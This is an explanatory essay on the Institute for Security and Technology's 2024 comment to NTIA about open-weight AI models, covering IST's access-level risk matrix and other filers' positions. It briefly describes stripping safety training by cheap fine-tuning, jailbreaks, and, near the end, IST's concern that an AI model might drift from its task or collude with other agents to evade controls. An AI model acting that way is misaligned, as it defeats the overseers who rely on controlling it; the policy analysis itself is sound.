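# The Institute for Security and Technology's comment to NTIA on the risks of open-weight AI models

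## The federal consultation on open-weight models and IST's part in it

In March 2024 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, filed a comment with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Department of Commerce agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA was preparing a report to the President on powerful AI models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, anyone can download. It had asked the public about the risks, the benefits and what the government should do. IST's comment drew on its December 2023 report, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, which rated six kinds of risk at seven levels of access to a model.

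### What changes when the weights are public

The consultation concerned foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Training is the expensive part. NTIA (2024) pointed out when it opened the consultation that anyone who has the finished weights can skip it.

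Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and offer the model only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Users have no access to the weights, and the developer can see their requests, refuse some of them, and close accounts.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. The term is narrower than "open source", because a developer can publish the weights and still hold back the training data and the code. Publishing the weights alone still changes a good deal, and NTIA's report from the consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), explains how in plain terms.

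Users can alter an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data to change its weights and so its behaviour. This takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. A small team can use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a language or culture that the developer neglected, but it can also remove safeguards. NTIA cited 2023 work by Gade and colleagues, who put the cost of removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B at under $200, with the model's performance intact.

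The developer also loses the ability to recall the model. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, but people who have already copied them can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

Finally, users can run the model on machines they own or rent, without sending any data to the developer. This may be the main attraction for a hospital or a bank, but it also means the developer cannot see when the model is misused.

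Closed models are not safe either, because users can "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts, and some can weaken their safeguards by fine-tuning them through an API. But a developer running an API can respond, for example by screening the data that users send or mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning. NTIA concluded that these defences do not reliably work on open-weight models. Takedown requests are also easier to direct at very large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres, than at small ones, which can run on private machines.

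The danger that should count against openness is the marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine or a closed chatbot, the marginal risk is zero, however dangerous that help is.

### The order behind the consultation

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which his successor later revoked. In Section 4.6, on models with widely available weights, Biden acknowledged both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", and gave the removal of safeguards as an example of a risk (Federal Register, 2023). He gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and report to the President with policy recommendations. NTIA, headed by the Assistant Secretary for Communications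 and Information, was to do this work in consultation with the Secretary of State.

Biden named three subjects that the consultation had to include:

- the risks from people fine-tuning these models or removing their safeguards;
- the benefits to AI innovation and research, including research into AI safety;
- the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage the risks and preserve the benefits.

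The assignment covered only "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines by several conditions that a model must all meet. The model must be trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which it learns by predicting parts of the data itself, without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and apply across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

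The order gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Two parts of the definition matter a great deal for open weights. A model counts even if its developer ships it with safeguards against dangerous uses, and a model that does not yet have a dangerous ability counts if someone could easily give it one. Both provisions concern what a user could turn a released model into, which is where open and closed weights differ most.

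The size condition works less well. NTIA read it as a minimum of 10 billion parameters, but its report listed as a limitation that many highly capable open-weight models were smaller. Parameter counts are also only a rough guide to ability, since better training methods let newer, smaller models match older, larger ones.

The order's best-known number, 10^26 computing operations used in training, comes from a separate section that set out which developers had to report their work to the government, though readers sometimes mistake it for part of this definition. The number applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions.

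### Nine groups of questions and thirty days

NTIA published its request for comment, a notice in which an agency puts questions to the public before it decides or reports, in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024. The docket number was NTIA-2023-0009 and comments were due by 27 March. The questions came in nine numbered groups:

1. What "open" and "widely available" should mean, how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and whether some forms of access carry more risk or benefit than others.
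2. How the risks of public weights compare with the risks of non-public weights.
3. What benefits public weights bring for competition, research, safety, equity and national security.
4. Whether releasing other components along with the weights changes the risks or benefits.
5. Technical matters: which evaluations help, which safeguards work, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already out.
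6. Legal and business matters, including licences and the lessons of open-source software.
7. Which voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms could manage the risks, what hosting services should do, and whether particular people or entities should be denied access.
8. How to make plans that will survive changes in the technology, and whether the 10^26 figure is a useful threshold in the long run.
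9. Anything else NTIA ought to consider.

The first group of questions concerned definitions. Biden's order does not define "widely available" and gives only the example of weights posted publicly on the internet. NTIA conceded that neither this term nor "openness" had a clear or agreed meaning. It asked whether to define "widely available" by the number of entities with access to the weights, with 10,000 and 1 million as possible cut-offs. It also asked whether there were promising new forms of access that might strike a better balance of benefit and risk. Commenters who thought the choice between open and closed was too crude could say so in response.

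In the second group of questions, NTIA asked about marginal risk without using the term. It asked how the security risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and of "other types of software systems and information resources". Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, was explicit about marginal risk in *National Security and Open Weight Models* (2024), a speech he gave on 21 March, before the deadline. He said the agency had already learned the importance of focusing on marginal risks and benefits, and that it had been encouraged to hear of a "gradient of openness" in place of a binary choice.

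Thirty days is not long for a list like this. On 14 March the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked for at least 60 more, in a *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024). NTIA kept the original deadline, and Richards (2024) repeated the complaint in the Chamber's own filing. A 60-day extension would have moved the deadline to 26 May and left NTIA only two months, instead of about four, to read the comments, write the report and clear it with other departments.

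Despite the short comment window, NTIA received 332 written comments, according to its 5 April announcement (NTIA, 2024). All of them are public on Regulations.gov. People could also reach the agency at two public events. CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open-Weight AI Models* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the organisations represented at Davidson's March speech.

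### What a comment could do

NTIA was writing advice for the President, who was free to ignore it. A comment could give the agency facts, arguments, vocabulary and proposals, but it could not amend or block a rule because NTIA had not proposed one.

A month later, IST commented on a binding rule proposed by another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule was meant to deter foreign hackers from abusing US cloud-computing services, partly by making providers identify their customers. IST's response, *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), addresses particular provisions. IST preferred an alternative in the draft that would exempt providers from the identification requirement if they ran programmes to deter abuse. It asked the bureau to allow time to set up such programmes, specify what they must contain,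 and guarantee due process before revoking approval of one. Unlike NTIA, which did not have to answer its 332 commenters, an agency making this kind of rule must answer the significant comments it receives, and a court can strike the rule down if it fails to.

NTIA invited "specific actionable proposals, rationales, and relevant facts", and it later wrote that its findings rested in large part on what it had heard from commenters and at its events. Its report quotes many of the filers by name in the endnotes. GitHub (2024), the code-hosting company, described the exercise in its own filing as a way to collect information now and build a framework for judging later whether policy measures might be needed. That seems about right. Commenters had a chance to shape how the government thought about the problem, which favoured organisations that already had a framework ready to use.

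### IST before it filed

IST was one of these. It is a California nonprofit, founded in 2020, that describes its mission as uniting technology and policy leaders to find solutions to emerging security problems. It has worked on ransomware, nuclear risk and the resilience of critical infrastructure. Its work on open models came from its AI Foundation Model Access Initiative, which studies how risk and opportunity change as access to a model widens from fully closed to fully open. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy concerned with AI and data science for social purposes, funded the project. IST thanked the foundation in the December 2023 report and publicised the support on 12 February 2024, two weeks before NTIA's notice, in *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024).

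IST focused on the risks of more open models because it considered the benefits "generally well understood", as it explained in *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the report. This focus was reasonable for a think tank, but it was narrower than NTIA's assignment, which covered both benefits and risks. A government cannot judge whether a release is worthwhile from risk ratings alone.

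NTIA already knew of IST's December 2023 report. Its request for comment, published a month before comments closed, cites the report in the second footnote under the name of its author, Zoë Brammer. This was the first outside research cited in the notice, since the first footnote only gives the legal definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "AI model". The second footnote also cites Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, and it supports an uncontroversial sentence about the growth of open models that people can fine-tune with ordinary computing resources.

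In footnote 14, NTIA cited IST alone for the claim that widely available weights and the falling cost of fine-tuning together "create opportunities for malicious actors" to do harm. In the next footnote, it cited the same report again, along with a *Washington Post* article, to support the concern that a lack of monitoring could make it easier to produce fake intimate images or mass disinformation.

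These citations have limited significance. NTIA introduced them with "see e.g.", the usual legal signal for an example among several, and citing a source in a footnote to a list of questions does not commit an agency to anything. NTIA also did not cite IST when it wrote that openness comes in gradients from fully closed to fully open, the idea around which IST had built its whole report. It cited Solaiman again and a group at Stanford University instead.

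## IST's seven levels of access and its ratings of risk

By late 2023, some AI developers had published a paper about a model without releasing the model, some had offered a chatbot without its weights, and others had released the weights without the training data. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, Zoë Brammer argued that the words "open" and "closed" could not describe this range, and ranked the kinds of release from least to most access.

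### How IST reached its ratings

IST worked on the question for six months. It held closed-door meetings of a working group of AI developers, researchers and practitioners, sent a survey to AI labs, think tanks, governments and universities, interviewed experts, and did its own research. Brammer names fifteen contributors, thanks others who preferred to stay anonymous, and warns that members do not necessarily endorse everything in the result.

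The group argued over the matrix of risk ratings through many rounds. Where the literature had gaps, Brammer relied on the members' collective judgment and said so. For one of the six risks, AI acting without human oversight, no known study had found such an outcome, so the whole row is the group's best estimate.

The ratings have five grades, from low to high, and are not based on probabilities or a formula. IST did not publish how many people answered the survey or how it turned their opinions into grades, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a "medium-high" rating was a consensus or a compromise.

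### The seven levels

The scale builds on the six steps in Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website, API access, downloadable and fully open. Brammer dropped staged release, added the publication of a paper, and split API access and downloads into two levels each.

- Level 0, fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can reach any part of the system. Brammer's examples are DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen.
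- Level 1, paper publication. The developer describes the model in a technical paper. This can help others prepare defences, but it also proves that a capability is possible and may make the model easier to copy. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the paper but could not have made the discovery themselves.
- Level 2, query API access. Users send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receive only its outputs. The developer can also limit how many requests each user makes. Brammer's example is "ChatGPT-2", apparently a slip, but ChatGPT would fit.
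- Level 3, modular API access. The model stays on the developer's servers, but users also learn about its training or see some of its components. This level is meant for research, with controls that prevent fine-tuning.
- Level 4, gated downloadable access. People can download the model after they register, apply or accept terms. The example is Meta's OPT-175B.
- Level 5, non-gated downloadable access. Anyone can download the model without terms of use, payment or later tracking, though the developer may withhold some components.
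- Level 6, fully open access. Anyone can download every component. The examples are BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, and Mistral 7B, from Mistral AI.

The scale has no level for fine-tuning through an API, a common form of closed access that some developers offer customers and that Solaiman had already mentioned. Level 2 gives users only outputs, and Level 3 rules out fine-tuning. The omission matters because fine-tuning through an API can weaken a model's safeguards.

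### Why gating is weak

Gating gives a developer some idea of who has the model, a record that those users accepted the terms, and a way to refuse or withdraw permission, but no control over copies.

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 under a noncommercial licence and said it would judge applications from researchers case by case. About a week after Meta began taking requests, someone leaked the weights. Fortune (2023) reported that the leak had appeared on the message board 4chan and that anyone could now download the model and tamper with it. Brammer recounts that developers soon produced many variants, often building on one another's work.

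Solaiman had called gated downloads an unreliable technical mechanism only weeks before, because approved users can send the weights to other people, but still thought gating was a worthwhile obstacle. Brammer came to much the same view, and the ratings reflect it. Gating lowers three of the six risks by one grade and leaves the other three unchanged, including malicious use, even though keeping out bad actors is an obvious reason for gating.

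### The full matrix

IST rates six risks. A race to the bottom occurs when competing labs cut corners on safety to release models faster. Malicious use covers fraud, disinformation, surveillance, attacks on infrastructure and conflict between states. Capability overhang refers to abilities that a model's developers did not foresee. Compliance failure means that nobody can enforce existing safeguards, licence terms or laws. Taking the human out of the loop means that a model makes and acts on decisions, or improves or copies itself, without human oversight. Reinforcing bias means entrenching existing prejudice and inequality through flawed data or design.

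The table follows Brammer's written explanation of each row. When the report came out, Nihill gave the risk of malicious use at Level 3 as low-medium in *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks*, but Brammer's text lists it as medium.

| Risk | Source | 0: Closed | 1: Paper | 2: Query API | 3: Modular API | 4: Gated download | 5: Non-gated download | 6: Fully open |
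|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Upstream | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Downstream | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Upstream | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
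| Human out of the loop | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Upstream | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The ratings for capability overhang and the race to the bottom both rise at Level 1 and fall again at Level 2, which does not quite fit Brammer's conclusion that risk generally rises with access and only bias fluctuates. The likely reason is that Level 1 is a published paper, which is different from access to a model. A developer can publish a paper about a model at any other level, so Level 1 is not really a step between no access and an API.

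### Two rows step by step

To use a model maliciously at Levels 0 and 1, an attacker has to build or reverse-engineer one, which takes a lot of money and expertise. At Level 2, the attacker has access to a working model and can try to jailbreak it. Level 3 reveals more about how the model works, which makes it easier to copy or alter. An attacker who can download the model needs much less skill to change it. At Level 6, attackers can adapt the model as far as their resources allow.

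The last step, from medium-high to high, is the hardest to justify, because an attacker with the weights can already fine-tune the model at Level 5. Level 6 mainly adds the training data and training code. Solaiman sees a danger in releasing training code, since people can repurpose it, but to explain the rating Brammer instead cites an experiment in which Gade and colleagues cheaply removed Llama 2-Chat's safety training. Meta had not released Llama 2's training data or training code, so the experiment is evidence about models below Level 6.

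The ratings for bias follow a different pattern. A fully closed model rates medium-high because its hidden biases can pass into products built on it. The rating falls to low when a candid technical paper exposes those biases. It rises to high at Level 2, where a service such as ChatGPT spreads any bias to millions of users who cannot inspect the model. It drops to medium-high at Level 3, where users are fewer and more expert and can see more of the model. It drops again to medium for downloadable models, because fewer people can run them and those who do can examine them. Full openness makes bias easiest to find, but the developer cannot trace people who keep using an old version, and Brammer judged that this drawback roughly cancels the benefit.

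This row combines how many people a model reaches with how easily outsiders can inspect it. Reach depends on popularity as much as on access. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) gives about 2.2 million downloads of Mistral 7B from Hugging Face in one month, and about 1.5 million of Llama 2. Download counts don't measure users, and ChatGPT's audience was larger. But a company can build one downloaded copy into a product with a large audience, and the reason for the lower rating then no longer applies.

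### Upstream, downstream and "winner takes all"

The "source" column separates risks by who drives them. Upstream risk comes from the model and its developer's choices about design and training, while downstream risk comes from what users do. Brammer thought upstream risk usually builds up through developers' inaction, such as not enforcing safety mechanisms, and downstream risk through users' actions, such as fine-tuning a model for fraud. The distinction is meant to help policymakers target the right party.

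Brammer writes that most of the benefits of openness are downstream and need time and money from many users, labs and regulators, while a single actor can sometimes cause harm with few new resources. This is a fair reason for caution, but the line between upstream and downstream is not always clear. Capability overhang is classed as upstream, yet its risk rating rises at Level 4 largely because users can fine-tune the model and bring out new abilities.

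The race-to-the-bottom row depends on Brammer's stated assumption of "winner takes all", in which a widely adopted model gains market share and future profits at its competitors' expense. When anyone can download a strong model, that model becomes the baseline for the whole industry, and leading labs may cut corners to stay ahead of it.

Without the assumption, the high ratings at Levels 5 and 6 have little support. Brammer also lists healthier competition and less risk of monopoly among the benefits of openness, and so treats more competition as both a benefit and a danger. It can be both, but if open models spread the market among many firms, "winner takes all" describes that market less well.

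### Placing Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on the scale

Llama 2 shows how hard the upper levels are to apply. Meta offered the model free for research and commercial use, but *Llama 2* (2023) states that users must comply with a licence and an acceptable-use policy. The standard licence does not cover companies with more than 700 million monthly users (Brammer writes "daily" instead of "monthly"). Level 5 excludes models with terms of use, so Llama 2 belongs at Level 4.

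Brammer puts Mistral 7B at Level 6. Mistral AI announced in *Mistral 7B* (2023) that the model can be used "without restrictions" under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues describe the architecture in a paper also titled *Mistral 7B* (2023) and link to code for running the model, but they provide neither the pretraining data nor the training code. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) classes both as closed.

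| Component or condition | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Public, Meta's licence | Public, Apache 2.0 |
| Code for running the model | Public, Meta's licence | Public, Apache 2.0 |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld |
| Pretraining data | Withheld | Withheld |
| Restrictions on use | Yes | No |
| Level by Brammer's definitions | 4 | 5 |

Mistral 7B is therefore a Level 5 model by Brammer's own definition. Solaiman also counted BLOOM, the other Level 6 example, as fully open, but its licence, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), restricts what people may do with it. BLOOM's release is more complete than Mistral 7B's, but its licence is more restrictive. A single scale cannot rank the two models because it combines the number of components released with the freedom to use them.

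The federal consultation concerned models with "widely available" weights. Llama 2, Mistral 7B and BLOOM all fit that description, so the government's category spans Levels 4 to 6, though it does not cover all of Level 4. Weights are widely available if anyone can get them by accepting terms, but not if access is limited to selected researchers, at least until somebody leaks them. The definition of downloadable access is looser still, since Brammer allows that a developer might withhold the weights. Anyone who wanted to use the scale in a rule about open weights would first have to redefine its levels in terms of access to the weights.

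### What the ratings leave out

An official using the matrix to decide whether a company should publish a model's weights would find a column for the type of release but nothing about how capable the model is. Brammer had cutting-edge models in mind, which narrows the problem, but Mistral 7B was a small model. In May 2024, it scored 1,074 on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from anonymous models, compared with 1,259 for GPT-4. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* found that the most open of the models it compared, such as Pythia and T5, performed worst. The models nearest to Level 6, where most of the "high" ratings are, were among the least capable at that time.

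The ratings also have no baseline. "High" could mean high compared with a closed model, with a search engine, or with a world that has no AI at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this comparison the centre of their method for judging misuse. It came out two months after Brammer's report and has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
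2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

IST applied the method to two threats. On the automated discovery of software flaws, it pointed out that attackers had long had free tools for this and that defenders could use the same tools to fix flaws first. It knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and judged the marginal risk low. This judgment applied to the models of early 2024, and assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

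Kapoor and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, where they found considerable marginal risk and real victims. Photoshop and face-swapping software already existed, but open image models were easier to use, and people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person. Many ran on a laptop or phone, and users could easily get round the safeguards. The researchers thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, but still feasible to crack down on versions tailored for abuse.

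Brammer's matrix has both threats in one cell, rated "medium-high". An official who saw that rating could not tell from it that one threat needed urgent action and the other, at the time, did not. Brammer also left out AI's effect on the balance between cyber offence and defence, which IST planned to study separately. This is a large omission from a row that includes attacks on critical infrastructure.

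Several of Kapoor's co-authors worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so they were hardly neutral. But their finding on intimate images goes against those employers' interests, and their standard is demanding for everyone. Kapoor's group reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues on which Brammer drew heavily. The group added that this did not necessarily make the analyses wrong.

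They acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with risks that nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse. Brammer's matrix at least has rows for unforeseen abilities, competitive pressure and bias, so the marginal-risk method could replace its malicious-use row but not the whole matrix.

A later criticism came from Solaiman, whose scale Brammer had adapted. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that releasing a component does not mean people can use it. They would also judge resourcing (hardware and cost), technical usability (such as interfaces and the skill required) and utility (such as the languages a model handles). They estimate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end graphics processors, costing more than $200,000 before the cost of servers, while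 anyone with an account could use the closed GPT-4. A Level 2 model can therefore be far more accessible than a Level 4 one to a person with little money or skill, including a criminal.

### IST's case for structured access

Brammer anticipated some of these objections, calling the scale "necessarily reductive" and acknowledging that it ignored the timing of releases and most limits on distribution. The report mentions that large models are hard to run at home and that developers can distil them into smaller ones. Brammer left benefits out of the matrix but discussed them in the text.

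The main argument against advocates of openness is that many of its benefits are possible without letting people download a model. Developers can use structured access, which means opening a model's components to outsiders gradually and under supervision. They can also limit how much each person uses a model, and governments can make developers and users liable for harm. Unlike a public release, these arrangements can change if something goes wrong. Mistral AI's model card for *Mistral 7B*, a publicly released model, gives a retirement date of 30 March 2025 but still offers the weights.

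This is a good argument for outside testing and some academic research, but it is weaker for a hospital that cannot send patient data to another company, or for scientists who need a model to stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Brammer lists gating among the alternatives to open release, despite having shown how little gating can do once people have the files.

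Brammer also pointed out that a rule aimed at US developers would not reach Falcon 40B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates. Brammer left the choice of mechanisms to the next phase of IST's project.

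## What IST recommended to NTIA, and what other filers wanted

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI foundation models* archive page does not list its comment to NTIA, and it is impossible to say what IST recommended without a copy of the text. IST's public statements from the same period and other filers' comments show what the choices were.

### What IST had said in public

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the executive order, IST published a statement commending it. IST also offered to help find gaps and shape solutions.

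Philip Reiner, the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), complained that much of the debate about "open source AI" was "ill-defined and lacks nuance", and argued that nobody could reduce the risks without defining them precisely. In February 2024, IST planned to collect reactions to its December report and risk matrix. It might then work out which measures should be voluntary and which regulatory, and what standards industry should follow at each level of access.

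About six weeks before NTIA's deadline, IST had published a way of describing risk but no view on who should be required to do what. Its report favoured structured access but did not settle whether the government should require it. NTIA asked about this in its seventh group of questions, which IST could not have answered fully by repeating the report.

The report's central idea, that openness is a spectrum, was also no longer distinctive. NTIA later quoted eight filers who described openness that way or in similar terms, including Google, Intel and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

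### Five other filers

The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) contains the most restrictive proposal of the five. The Center, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks, wanted to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. It also wanted better methods for monitoring AI and forecasting when highly capable systems might arrive. The restriction depends on these methods, because officials would have to recognise a high-risk model before its developer published it.

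The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposed restrictions. It predicted that they would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive without reducing risk, and it wanted US officials to defend open models abroad as well. Its main precedent was strong encryption, which spread in the 1990s even though the US government restricted its export. The comparison holds for the spread of copied weights, but not for the harm from a model that helped someone make a pathogen, because encryption mostly protects people.

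In a comment published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), Rishi Bommasani and other scholars urged NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. They thought public weights were essential for several kinds of safety and security research. They were more guarded about competition than many supporters of openness, expecting open models to help companies that build products on them but not to make the markets for computing power and specialised chips less concentrated.

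The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worried about biological risks. Its example, which NTIA quotes, was Evo, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in February 2024. Within a month, someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, so the example shows only how easily users can add biological abilities to a model. The Center wanted the government to prepare export controls in case a dangerous model appeared, rather than impose them immediately.

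The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, wanted assessments of marginal risk to also compare a model with smaller ones that carry similar risks and are much harder to control. If a model that fits on a laptop can do the same damage, restricting the large one achieves little. The group also valued "white-box" audits, in which testers examine a model's internals as well as its answers. It reported, as a benefit of openness, that researchers had used Mistral 7B's weights to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. The saving helps small businesses, though it presumably makes harmful fine-tuning cheaper too.

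### Agreement on marginal risk, disagreement on the burden of proof

Filers who wanted quite different policies used the phrase "marginal risk". NTIA quotes 17 submissions that used it or relied on the idea. Databricks, a data and AI company, concluded that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". GitHub thought the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. Johns Hopkins cited the same framework by Kapoor and colleagues but wanted controls ready in case they were needed.

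The filers differed mainly over what to do when evidence is missing. Johns Hopkins pointed out that none of the small studies had tested a dual-use foundation model deliberately trained on relevant material such as virology papers, or examined how chatbots and biological design tools might work together. It also knew of no published evaluation of how much tools like Evo could help someone design a bioweapon. Here, "no evidence of marginal risk" means that nobody has tested for it, which is a much weaker finding than a test that found no risk.

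Still, a missing test is not evidence of danger either, and a government that restricted every untested model would restrict nearly all of them. Johns Hopkins recommended preparing the controls but holding off on using them, which seems the most sensible response, provided somebody then does the tests.

### How much time a restriction could buy

NTIA had asked how long open models take to match closed ones. A dangerous ability is likely to appear first in a closed model, so this lag is the time governments and defenders have to prepare.

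The Center for AI Policy compared the leading models on benchmarks and estimated that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones. Unlearn.AI, a company that applies AI to clinical trials, estimated that they were six months to a year behind OpenAI's models. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap was closing, because an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2, while Llama 2 70B had rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight months. Meta said no general estimate was possible, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, thought the lag depended mostly on funding.

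Biden had given the Commerce Department about nine months just to consult the public and write a report. If open models trail closed ones by six months rather than eighteen, an open equivalent of a dangerous closed model could be released before a similar review finished.

### The best case on each side

OpenAI's comment gave supporters of closed weights a real example. It described how the company worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible with public weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with the company. The argument is limited but sound, though OpenAI has an interest in making it because it sells access to closed models.

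Hackers who lose an account can switch to another model. NTIA's report cites the security company CrowdStrike on criminals who were already using Llama 2. One developer's monitoring therefore protects the public only to the extent that its model is better than those anyone can download. This is a reason to keep the most capable models closed, at least for a time, but it gives little reason to restrict models that only match what is already public. Foreign developers complicate even the case for keeping the most capable models closed. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, advised officials to consider who abroad could build an equally capable model before trying to control one.

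The most persuasive argument against restrictions combined the visible benefits of open models with doubts about whether restrictions would work. Businesses and researchers were using open models, and outsiders could inspect them. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told NTIA that responsibly developed open models were probably less prone to harm and misuse overall than models outsiders could not audit. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, also raised the possibility that publishing weights is constitutionally protected speech. In an April 2024 *Lawfare* article, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein disputed that there was any general right of this kind.

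The main reply is that a government can't retrieve weights once thousands of people have copied them, whereas it can lift an unnecessary restriction, though some research and business would be lost in the meantime. This argument is strongest for catastrophic risks and weakest for everyday ones, where society can adapt afterward.

Structured access, which IST had favoured in December, was meant to avoid this choice. RAND similarly argued to NTIA that structured access could provide many of the benefits of public weights with less risk. Anthony Barrett, who filed separately, wanted developers to begin with restricted access and publish weights only after a long enough period without serious harm.

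The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University, noted that most biological design tools come from academic laboratories, and that many academics lack the time, money and infrastructure to run an API. The models that most worried Johns Hopkins therefore come from the developers least able to provide structured access. A government that wanted to require structured access for these tools would probably have to pay for the hosting or host the models itself.

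### IST's later work

After the consultation, IST moved away from asking how open a model should be. Kangeter (2024), in *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, published that June, divided the life of an AI system into seven stages:

1. data collection and preprocessing;
2. model architecture;
3. training and evaluation;
4. deployment;
5. application;
6. user interaction;
7. ongoing monitoring and maintenance.

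The idea is to match each safeguard to the stage where someone can apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's October 2024 overview, *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI*, lists the report as the successor to the risk matrix and mentions five guiding principles for reducing risk. Kangeter tested the approach on malicious use, one of the six risks in the matrix. This filled a gap, since the matrix rated risks but didn't include ways to address them.

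IST also published a report in October 2024 on AI in cybersecurity, a subject the December 2023 report had left for later. It published another in December 2024 on past compliance failures. IST drew on all of this work in its next filing on foundation models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which responded to draft voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency. Steve Kelly, IST's chief trust officer, signed the filing on 14 March 2025.

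IST wanted NIST to adopt IST's own seven-stage scheme instead of one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose stages overlap and need not come in order. IST feared this would make it hard to aim a safeguard at the right stage. That concern is reasonable for a closed model, but a user of an open-weight model can return to the training stage after release and undo what the developer did there, so the OECD's scheme may be more accurate.

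The filing also proposed a new practice in which developers would keep measuring how well they detect and respond to misuse, study the cases they miss, and share the lessons. The recommendation follows from IST's premise that AI changes quickly and safeguards go out of date. But it assumes that developers can see how people use their models. IST offered no alternative for developers who publish their weights, even though it drew on a report subtitled *Tackling the Risk of Malicious Use Amid Implications of Openness*.

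Two other recommendations concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. IST warned that as agents act on the results of earlier decisions, the link between what a deployer intended and what happens grows weaker, which makes liability harder to assign. It also asked NIST to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat that might drift from its assigned task or even collude with other agents to evade controls. IST admitted that research on this was underdeveloped. It had raised a similar concern in its 2023 matrix, in a row on AI acting without human oversight that also rested on expert judgment.

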